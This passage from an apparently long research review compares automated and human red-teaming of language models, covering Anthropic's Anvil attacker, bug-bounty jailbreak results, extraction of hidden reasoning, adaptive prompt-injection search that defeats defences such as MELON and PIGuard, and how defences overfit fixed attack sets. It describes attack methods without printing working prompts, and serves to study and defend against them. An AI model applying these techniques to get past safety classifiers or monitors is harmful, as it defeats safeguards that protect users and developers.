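The labels were also unreliable. Claude identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. Mulla and colleagues say they accepted a session as automated if either model flagged it, but that rule should have produced at least 881 sessions, not 868. They acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

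Users applied automation to a challenge in 347 cases, and in 187 of these they also worked on it by hand. The study counts the mixed cases as automated, even though some of the successful prompts may have come from manual sessions. Users succeeded in 63.1 per cent of the mixed cases and 76.9 per cent of the purely automated ones, so this choice did not create the gap. Success may have been lower in the mixed cases because users switched methods when a challenge proved difficult.

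Automation was rare, but the paper gives its share as 5.2 per cent of users in one place and 5.2 per cent of attacks in another. The 347 cases are about 5.2 per cent of all user-challenge pairs, which is probably what the figure measures.

On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often did so 5.2 times as quickly as those who used programs. The study timed users from their first submission, so the times include breaks but exclude any time spent writing a program beforehand. For a single puzzle, the real advantage of working by hand may therefore be larger than measured. Writing a program is more worthwhile if its author can reuse it.

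### Anthropic's Anvil

Anthropic has published a more direct comparison between people and an AI attacker. It pays outsiders through bug bounties to find jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all its bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties. The company was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, and it declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

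In November, Anthropic published a post about the resulting system, Anvil. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 summarises it in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel against a target model and its classifiers. Each session reads the target's replies and adjusts its next request, and researchers can supply strategies to start from. Anthropic built Anvil because a developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while attackers have weeks or months afterwards.

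Anthropic compared Anvil's jailbreaks with the best human submissions from bounties held between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The main test paired eight questions from the bounties with each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers, for 24 pairs. In 24 to 48 hours, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had for 23 pairs and tied on the other. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

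Anthropic used a demanding human baseline, the best submission for each pair. OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-Red scored 84 per cent and people 13 per cent, probably used an average over human attacks. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when Anthropic held the number of requests constant, so its advantage did not come only from sending more. Anvil's three universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on several questions with small changes, beat the best two human entries in both average and worst-case severity.

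However, the 24 pairs use the same eight questions three times, against related classifiers, so they are not independent tests and a single weakness could account for several wins. The original goal included chemical weapons, but Anthropic reports the comparison only for biological ones. Anthropic also built the attacker and the classifiers, and judged the result itself. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) pointed out that the October announcement included no independent validation.

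Anthropic then compared how people and Anvil had attacked the biological classifiers. It sampled the records of both and had Claude describe the attacks and group them into 54 strategies. People used 48 of these and Anvil used 36, with 30 used by both. But Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

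People thus tried a wider range of strategies, but Anvil was usually better at carrying out those that both used. If Anvil never uses some of the 18 human strategies, running it for longer won't produce them, although researchers could add them to its starting list. Their low scores suggest that many would add little, but some may have scored badly only because people carried them out less well than Anvil would have. The counts are also uncertain, because a strategy missing from a sample of Anvil's attacks may appear elsewhere in its records, and a different grouping by Claude would have changed all three numbers.

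#### Hacking tasks

In cybersecurity, Anvil had to make a protected model complete hacking tasks in a simulated environment without setting off its classifiers. Outside experts attacked the same kind of target. Six tasks and four model endpoints (ways of reaching a model) made 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 and reported success on 11. Anthropic's review of the records found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic's definition required the protected model to carry out every step, so only two of the successes counted. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations, taking between 0.5 and 3.5 hours to find its first break.

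Anthropic's strict definition is reasonable for measuring the protected model's safeguards. But a real attacker could use a helper model, so the nine expert successes it excludes may matter in practice. Anvil did better than the experts under either definition, but the experts' success rate is 9 per cent under the strict definition and 50 per cent under the looser one.

Finding a universal jailbreak was even harder for people. In one cybersecurity test, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding one for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's recent models.

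The safeguards made attacks harder for Anvil despite its high success rate. 智东西 reports that most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The cost of an attack rose by a factor of up to 28. On ExploitBench, the hardest of the four benchmarks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task. For a developer whose safeguards will eventually fail, the increase in messages and cost is more informative than the success rate. A company that monitors accounts also has thousands of messages in which to notice an attack.

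#### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Anthropic also used Anvil to test classifiers that are meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Researchers scored each leak for completeness and counted those above a set threshold as substantial. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe.

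The factor of 235 is less precise than it looks because it depends on a single first success for each side. If each request had a fixed and independent chance of success, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true ratio would be about 12 to 4,500. Anvil would still have a large advantage at the bottom of that range. The later results are better evidence, since Anvil succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks in the number of requests that the experts needed for their first leak.

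The experts evidently used programs to send their requests, as people did on Crucible. They sent about 2.04 million in total, compared with 132,000 from Anvil. They took more than 27 hours to find the first leak, and if they sent the 102,200 requests in roughly that time, they averaged about one per second. The difference was probably that people chose a strategy and ran it many times, whereas Anvil could change its approach after each reply.

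#### Using Anvil to measure a defence

Running Anvil from scratch on a new version of a classifier takes about a day. Anthropic therefore built a replay library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Replaying these sessions took three hours and ranked the versions in the same order as full runs did. That is enough to choose between two versions, but strategies that worked on an old classifier may miss a weakness that a new one introduces.

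Anthropic measured its progress against reasoning leaks in three ways. A static test replayed fixed requests, an adaptive test let Anvil respond to the defence, and a third measure tracked how often extraction succeeded in live user traffic. For the adaptive test, the table gives the number of requests Anvil needed before half its sessions produced a substantial leak.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
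|---|---|---|
| Static: attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: extraction success, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic: extraction success, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved. The static miss rate fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only 3 to 3.5 times as many requests. These factors are not directly comparable because the units differ, but a developer who had seen only the static result might have thought the problem was almost solved, even though Anvil could still get through with a few thousand requests.

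The live figures are valuable because they come from people who were not in a test. Extraction still succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time on Opus 5. Anthropic says it made other improvements to its defences during the same period, so it does not attribute the whole decline to Anvil. Attackers may also have changed what they tried, or moved to another model.

### Matching the budgets

Whether a human expert or an automated attacker does better can depend on whether the evaluator counts requests or money. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, sends 100 requests an hour and finds one weakness per 2,000 requests. Each weakness takes 20 hours and costs $2,000. An automated attacker that finds one weakness per 10,000 requests, at two cents per request, costs $200 per weakness. The expert needs a fifth as many requests but costs ten times as much. If the target's owner blocks accounts after 3,000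 requests, the expert is more dangerous. A developer testing its own model would probably choose the automated attacker.

Counting queries at least allows comparisons between campaigns of different lengths. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic classifier that reads a model's output together with the user's input, and reports tests by human red teamers. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, the change reduced the discovery rate from 0.019 to 0.009 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or from roughly one per 53,000 queries to one per 111,000. If queries were independent, a campaign of 100,000 would have had an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one vulnerability before the change and a 59 per cent chance after. A million queries at the lower rate would produce only about nine vulnerabilities, so rates this low usually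 depend on a handful of findings.

Human labour is harder to count, especially in contests. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long contest in February 2025 in which 339 researchers logged more than 300,000 chat interactions with a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four teams shared $55,000, or about 18 cents per interaction. That figure understates the value of the labour because most participants earned nothing. If each had worked for ten hours at $50 an hour, the contest would have used almost $170,000 of labour.

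Even successful participants may earn little. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in nearly a year and made $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. Prize money therefore understates the cost of human labor when evaluators compare it with the cost of computing. Anthropic's roadmap gives no computing cost for Anvil's 24- to 48-hour runs, so it doesn't show whether Anvil cost less than the bounties. Running many sessions at once reduces the elapsed time but doesn't necessarily save money.

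Anthropic also has access that outsiders normally lack. 智东西 reports that its previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. An outsider would normally see only whether a request got through. Anthropic can also run Anvil without the usual safeguards on the Claude model that writes the attacks. When switched on, those safeguards blocked up to 97 per cent of test sessions, 85 per cent of them at the first request. Outsiders would need to get round them or use a different model. Since Anvil did better with stronger versions of Claude, a weaker substitute would probably do worse.

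Prior knowledge is the hardest to equalise, because automated attackers often learn from people. Forbes reports that Gray Swan uses data from its human contests to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks systems to find weaknesses. Shade's query count in a later test would not include the work of the people whose attacks it learned from. Anvil's starting strategies may give it a similar advantage, although human experts also read published attacks.

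| Comparison | Equal or nearly equal | Unequal or uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible users with and without automation | Challenges, access | Skill, working time, requests, computing |
| Anvil and bounty participants | Questions and classifiers; requests, for average severity only | Working time, computing, prior knowledge, probably access |
| Anvil and outside cybersecurity experts | Most tasks and models | Working time, computing, prior knowledge, use of helper models, probably access |
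| Anvil and experts seeking reasoning leaks | Requests, when comparing results at about 102,200 | Working time, computing, prior knowledge, probably access |
| Anvil and Anthropic's previous system | Tasks, approximate attack budget | Tools |

The last comparison is the best matched. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the previous system completed 75. But no people took part, so the result shows only that Anthropic built a better automated attacker. Of the comparisons with people, two partly equalise the number of requests, and none equalises working time, computing or prior knowledge. Nasr and colleagues also had difficulty comparing labour with computing when they ran a human contest alongside automated attacks.

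The unequal comparisons are still useful to a developer with a release deadline. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks in two days than people had found in months, and the developer may not care whether this was due to better strategy, better access or more computing. The causes matter more when someone uses the result to predict what outside attackers could do or to decide whether human testers are still worth employing.

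### The cost of checking

Automation also shifts human work from writing attacks to checking them. Suppose an automated attacker makes 100,000 attempts and 500 of them succeed. A judge model catches 95 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the failures. It will flag 475 successes and 995 failures, so fewer than a third of the 1,470 flagged cases are real. A person who spends five minutes on each case would need 122.5 hours to check them all. If each attempt costs one cent, the attack costs $1,000. Paying a reviewer $60 an hour would cost another $7,350.

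More judges can reduce this work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, which produced hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three judge models then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If each of three judges in the example above independently misjudged 10 per cent of the flagged cases, the majority would misjudge about 2.8 per cent. This would leave about 490 flagged cases, 94 per cent of them real, and cut the human checking to 41 hours. The actual reduction is likely to be smaller, because language models often misjudge the same replies.

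Checking an attack's results can easily take longer than the attack itself. At five minutes each, the roughly 573 apparent successes from Dreadnode's three-hour case study would take a person about 48 hours to check. Some would take much longer. Help Net Security reports that the published outputs included chemical synthesis steps, and only a specialist could judge whether they would work.

For some targets, a program can check success almost for free. Crucible confirms each solution with a cryptographically signed token, and some of Anvil's hacking tasks require the target to read a protected marker. These checks show that an attack reached its goal, but not that it stayed within the threat model. Anthropic had to examine the records of the cybersecurity experts' attacks to discover that the experts had used helper models.

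## Fixed attack sets and attacks that adapt to the defence

Anvil rewrites its requests after reading each reply, which a fixed prompt list cannot do. Researchers call such an attack "adaptive", but they use the same word for three different activities:

- An evaluator can redesign an attack after studying the defence. Athalye and colleagues use the word in this sense. In their definition, the attacker builds the attack once the defence is fully specified, and has to take account of any later change to it.
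- An attacker can revise each attempt in response to the target's last reply, as PAIR does.
- A developer can retrain an attacker model as the defence changes, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

Redesigning an attack requires knowledge of the defence, revising it requires access to the target, and retraining it requires computing power. An evaluator can do any one of these without the others. For example, PAIR follows the same procedure against every target, so an evaluator could run it on a new defence without having thought about that defence.

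### Redesigning an attack by hand

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences against adversarial examples in 2020, and nearly all the designers had already tested their own work with what they called adaptive attacks. The share of papers that did so had risen from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018. But many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues therefore published their reasoning for each defence as well as the final attack. They read the paper and the code, looked for an assumption that might be false, chose a loss to test it, and used the result to plan the next attempt.

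One of the 13 was a detector that Roth and colleagues had proposed in 2019. It assumes that random noise disturbs the classifier's scores for an adversarial image more than its scores for an ordinary one. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted label over some other label $i$, meaning the difference between their scores. The detector adds random noise $\delta$ to the image many times and computes how much of the lead disappears on average:

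$$D_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

It rejects the image if $D_i(x)$ is above a threshold for at least one label. The table uses made-up figures and a threshold of 2 to show which images would be rejected.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| PGD attack | 12 | 5 | 7 | Rejected |
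| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.2 | −3 | 3.2 | Rejected |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary photograph | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |

PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead, and noise removes much of that lead. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two labels, so noise pushes the image back across it. The detector therefore catches both attacks, but for opposite reasons. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that neither an abnormally large lead nor closeness to the boundary was essential to an adversarial image. They expected an attack to succeed if the classifier's confidence and its sensitivity to noise were no higher for the altered image than for an ordinary one.

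They chose a loss to match. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph $x_t$ from another class, such as a dog, and alters the cat picture until the classifier gives it nearly the same scores $z$ as the dog:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The designers had claimed that the detector caught 71.4 per cent of attacks. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17 per cent of the altered images. A more elaborate version, which used ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each image, caught only 10 per cent. Each of the ten tests can reject an image, so every test has to be more lenient to avoid rejecting too many ordinary photographs.

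Some altered images were still detected, apparently because they were too sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the new loss over random noise, and detection fell to zero, below the rate of false alarms on ordinary images. The designers had also tried averaging over noise, but their attack did worse because it used the usual PGD loss, which still produced overconfident predictions.

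Watching how an attack behaves can be as important as measuring its success rate. Another of the 13 defences used a component designed to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on it for 400 steps and saw the loss jump up and down, which meant the attack was finding adversarial images mostly by luck. They replaced each gradient with an average over 20,000 random perturbations. The new attack reduced the accuracy of a version that also used adversarial training from the 50.0 per cent its designers had claimed to 0.16 per cent.

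No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. For example, an attack that copies the scores of an ordinary photograph would probably fail if the detector protected an adversarially trained classifier, because such classifiers make those scores hard to copy.

### When people beat the automated attacks

Language-model researchers initially relied on automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with experienced red teamers at the data company Scale AI. Both were tested on four defended models, with 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench as the goals. Up to three people worked independently on each behaviour, for at most 30 minutes each. The table counts automation as successful on a behaviour if any of the six attacks elicited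 it.

| Defence | Automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (from its designers' tests) | 70.4% |

The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. Cygnet looked better than Circuit Breakers under automated attack, but people broke it more often. This comparison is rough, because Cygnet's designers may have tested it under different settings.

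People had a large advantage because they could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92 per cent of the human successes on HarmBench took more than one message. The experiment therefore can't separate human ingenuity from the benefit of several turns, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that people are better. They also estimate that human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might have given a different result.

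Still, the defences were much weaker than the automated tests had suggested. The attacks' default settings probably explain part of the gap, since a stronger automated attack later did far better against Circuit Breakers.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in 2025, including Circuit Breakers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either stored prompts or generic attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack:

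- The gradient attack was GCG as originally published. They used it on only one defence.
- The reinforcement-learning attack used an attacker model that had read the method section of the defence's paper. It made five attempts per session, reading the target's reply and a score after each one. Its parameters then changed according to the results of 32 sessions per test case. This attack combines redesign, revision and retraining.
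- The search attack kept a pool of candidate prompts. A language model rewrote promising ones, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best returned to the pool. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the main automated results. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Approach | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
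|---|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% or more |
| | RPO | RL and gradient | 98% and 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | RL | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| A secret check | Data Sentinel | RL | 100% |
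| | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence, so the table does not show which kind of attack is strongest. The benchmarks also differ, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences.

The two MELON results show how much an attack can gain from knowledge of the defence. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from outside text, and MELON flags it. The method assumes that the attacker does not know about the second run. Search that revised its prompts without this knowledge succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios. It succeeded in 95 per cent when the attacker model had full details of the defence.

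Search also succeeded where a stored attack failed. Nasr and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection with both kinds of attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The query count is the median over the scenarios in which search succeeded.

| Target | Stored attack | Search | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign, the same model after defensive training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
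| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

After Llama's defensive training, search still broke nearly every scenario, though it needed more than twice as many queries. Measured by the stored attack alone, the training appeared to make Llama seven times as robust. PIGuard gave more protection, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

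Search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, at rates from 47 to 81 per cent depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those figures, but did not test this. They also say that the prompt-based defences added no robustness, although Spotlighting reduced search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent. That drop may be partly due to chance, because the results of search vary a lot from run to run.

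People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because many participants attempted each scenario and search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75 per cent, or roughly two more scenarios than search, and the other two did worse than search. In 2025 a good automated attack was already nearly as successful as a very good individual, but an evaluator who relied on it alone would have missed weaknesses that a large group of people could find.

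Nasr and colleagues do not show that every defence fails. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection can't change the plan. These systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

### Fixed templates and adaptive search on the same goals

Comparisons between stored and adaptive attacks often use different goals or judges for each. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using the same 7,826 harmful goals for each of its four families of attack. The study expands the earlier test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and uses an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker.

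Franco found that one of the original three judges had confirmed 99 to 100 per cent of the attacks it assessed, so a majority required only one more vote. The expanded version uses five judges from different companies and counts an attack as successful only if at least four agree. It also adds a newer model, Fable 5.1. The table gives success rates as a share of attempts.

| Attack family | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
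|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (on some of the goals) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static templates apply six fixed transformations to a request, such as encoding it or placing it in a role-play. These almost always failed against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so an evaluator who used only the templates would have concluded that both models were almost fully robust. Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as the templates against Opus 4.8 and about 140 times as often against Fable 5.

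Franco's way of counting attempts exaggerates the difference. Each template applied to a goal counts as one attempt, but so does a whole tree search, which can send many prompts. The templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 goals, or 1.0 per cent. Measured by the share of goals broken, tree search was at least 8 times as successful as the templates against Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as successful against Fable 5.

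It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from adapting to replies. Just over half of tree search's successes against both Fable models came at its first step. In the standard algorithm, the attacker model writes its first-step prompts before seeing any reply. The persuasion attack never uses replies, but did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Writing a new, plausible argument for each goal may therefore account for much of the advantage over fixed templates. Testing this would require running the same attacker model with and without access to the replies.

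### Fixed and human tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, against both human attackers and a fixed set of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the synthetic prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent with the classifiers switched on.

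In an earlier bug bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and Anthropic ran the fixed test on an updated version.

The fixed test used an easier definition of success than the bounty, so the roughly 440 prompts that got through do not necessarily show a weaker defence. It measured how often known kinds of attack got past the classifiers, and a prompt could succeed without leading to a method that worked on other questions. The bounty tested whether people could find such a method.

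The week-long public contest in February 2025, on which participants spent about 3,700 hours, had a different outcome. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, so Anthropic would have reported no successes if it had ended the contest then. Four participants or teams answered them all in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader made the attackers' work easier by showing them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the contest, though it could do so in ordinary use.

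Further testing found attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless when the classifiers read them separately. Anthropic's newer system therefore reads the two together. Red teamers spent 1,700 hours on it, made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement over the old system. If red teamers had found one in the old system every 3,700 hours on average, they would still have had about a 63 per cent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

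In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute later announced what it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

### How a defence overfits its tests

A model overfits when it does well on the examples used to develop it but not on new ones. Suppose a fixed set has 1,000 prompts, 900 in four familiar styles and 100 in a fifth, and prompts in each style succeed 40 per cent of the time. A developer trains the model until prompts in the four familiar styles always fail. The measured success rate drops from 40 to 4 per cent, but an attacker who uses only the fifth style still succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

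In general, if $w_s$ is the share of the set that uses style $s$ and $q_s$ is how often that style works, then

$$\sum_s w_s\, q_s \;\leq\; \max_s q_s$$

Testing against a fixed set of attacks measures their average success rate, while an adaptive attacker searches for the attack with the highest success rate. Training a defence on familiar attacks can greatly lower the average without changing the maximum.

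A developer can overfit a fixed attack set without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a defence. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 10 per cent and differ only in which prompts they fail on. If the developer tests each version on the same 100 prompts and keeps the best, that version will typically fail on about 5 per cent of those prompts but about 10 per cent of new ones.

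The same thing can happen with an automated attacker, even one that writes new prompts every time. If it relies on a few strategies, the defence may learn to recognise those and little else, as GPT-5.6 may have done with GPT-Red's. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, several of which combined adversarial training with another technique and ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak.

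Retraining the attacker reduces the problem, because a defence can't rely on blocking earlier attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training similarly generates new attacks against the current classifier throughout training. Nasr and colleagues point out that the resulting robustness covers only the kind of attack used in training. They also advise against treating their own automated attacks as a target to beat, since a defence built to stop those attacks could fail against others.

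A defence can pass its tests and then fail even if it was not overfitted to them. Li and colleagues excluded defences that developers had optimised against a particular attack, but people still broke all four of the others, because the tests those defences had passed did not include conversations.

### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed sets take little compute to run. An evaluator can send each stored prompt once, whereas the reinforcement-learning attack on the 12 defences made up to 160 attempts per test case and also required training an attacker model. A developer who changes a model every few days can run a fixed set after each change.

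Fixed attack sets are also good at detecting regressions, which are weaknesses that an update introduces. Suppose an old version fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails on 50. If the evaluator had used different prompts for each version, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 45 comparisons. With the same prompts, the evaluator can see which results changed. If the update fixed 5 failures and introduced 25, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 3,000 comparisons. The developer can also investigate the 25 prompts on which only the new version fails.

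An adaptive attacker gives every model a different test, which can make comparisons hard to interpret. Franco switched to a newer attacker model between testing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent. The rise suggests a serious regression, but the newer attacker may also have written better arguments, so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size. The persuasion attack ignores the target's replies, so Franco could have removed this doubt by storing the original prompts and sending them to both models.

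A fixed attack set becomes less informative as models improve. GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's stored attack in every scenario, with no defence and with each of seven defences. The set therefore could not show whether any of the defences made the model more robust, although it could still detect a later update that made the model less robust.

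## Coverage and interpretability

An adaptive attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks, but a developer has to repair the weaknesses behind them. How much the attacks help the developer depends on their interpretability and on their coverage, meaning how many of the target's weaknesses they expose.

Reading an attack, naming its strategy and knowing why the target failed are three different things. Suppose a publisher's chatbot refuses to name the murderer in a novel until a user sends it a long apple pie recipe followed by the question. Anyone can read this prompt, and most people would call the recipe a distraction. But the chatbot may have failed because its filter checks only the first 500 words of a message, because long messages weaken the effect of the developer's instructions, or because it reveals the name one time in 20 whatever the user writes. These faults need different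 repairs, and nobody can tell from the prompt alone which one caused the failure.

An attack whose changes to the input are unreadable to people can be easier to explain than one whose changes are readable. Athalye and colleagues changed images in ways that look like noise, but they knew why their attack on thermometer encoding worked, because they had designed it to test whether the encoding was masking gradients.

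### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker model that earns a reward only for success has no reason to look for a second strategy once it has a good one. Suppose strategy A works 60 per cent of the time and strategy B works 50 per cent, and the model starts out using them equally often. The highest average reward comes from using A every time. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by $\beta$, the ideal attacker would use A more often than B by a factor of

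$$e^{(0.6-0.5)/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.7 and B stays in regular use. If $\beta$ is 0.005, the factor is about 485 million.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used a weight of 0.005, although the training rule differed in some details. In each of three runs, Tava trained an attacker model and a defender together and rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal fell by 37 to 39 per cent, while the success rate of first attempts rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent.

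Hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction, accounted for 14 per cent of early successful attacks and 63 per cent of late ones. The attacks also became longer, which tends to reduce the measured distance between them. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, variety fell by 28 to 32 per cent.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested whether the attacks became less varied because the defender had learned to block everything else. When the training was repeated against a defender that never changed, the attacks lost variety sooner. In the run where the defender did learn, more than 80 per cent of the late attacks began with the same four words. These succeeded 62 per cent of the time, but attacks with other openings still succeeded 52 per cent of the time, so the attacker had mostly abandoned attacks that worked nearly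 as well. Tava ran each condition only once and did not try a different reward, so the experiment does not prove that rewarding only success caused the loss of variety.

Narrow attacks can make poor training material for a defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. During training against the same small model, PISmith succeeded 68.75 per cent of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39 per cent. The study then trained the model to resist each attacker's successful injections and tested it with three kinds of attack it had not seen. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time after training on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 per cent after training on RL-Hammer's. The paper attributes the weaker defence from PISmith's attacks only partly to their repetitiveness, since the two methods differ in other ways.

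### Rewards for novelty

The obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from research on exploration in reinforcement learning. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the target's reply and $\pi$ is the attacker model, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\Big]$$

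The first two terms are the usual reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The third favours prompts the attacker would rarely write, which keeps its output random. The two $B$ terms reward novelty. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls as a prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts, and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs.

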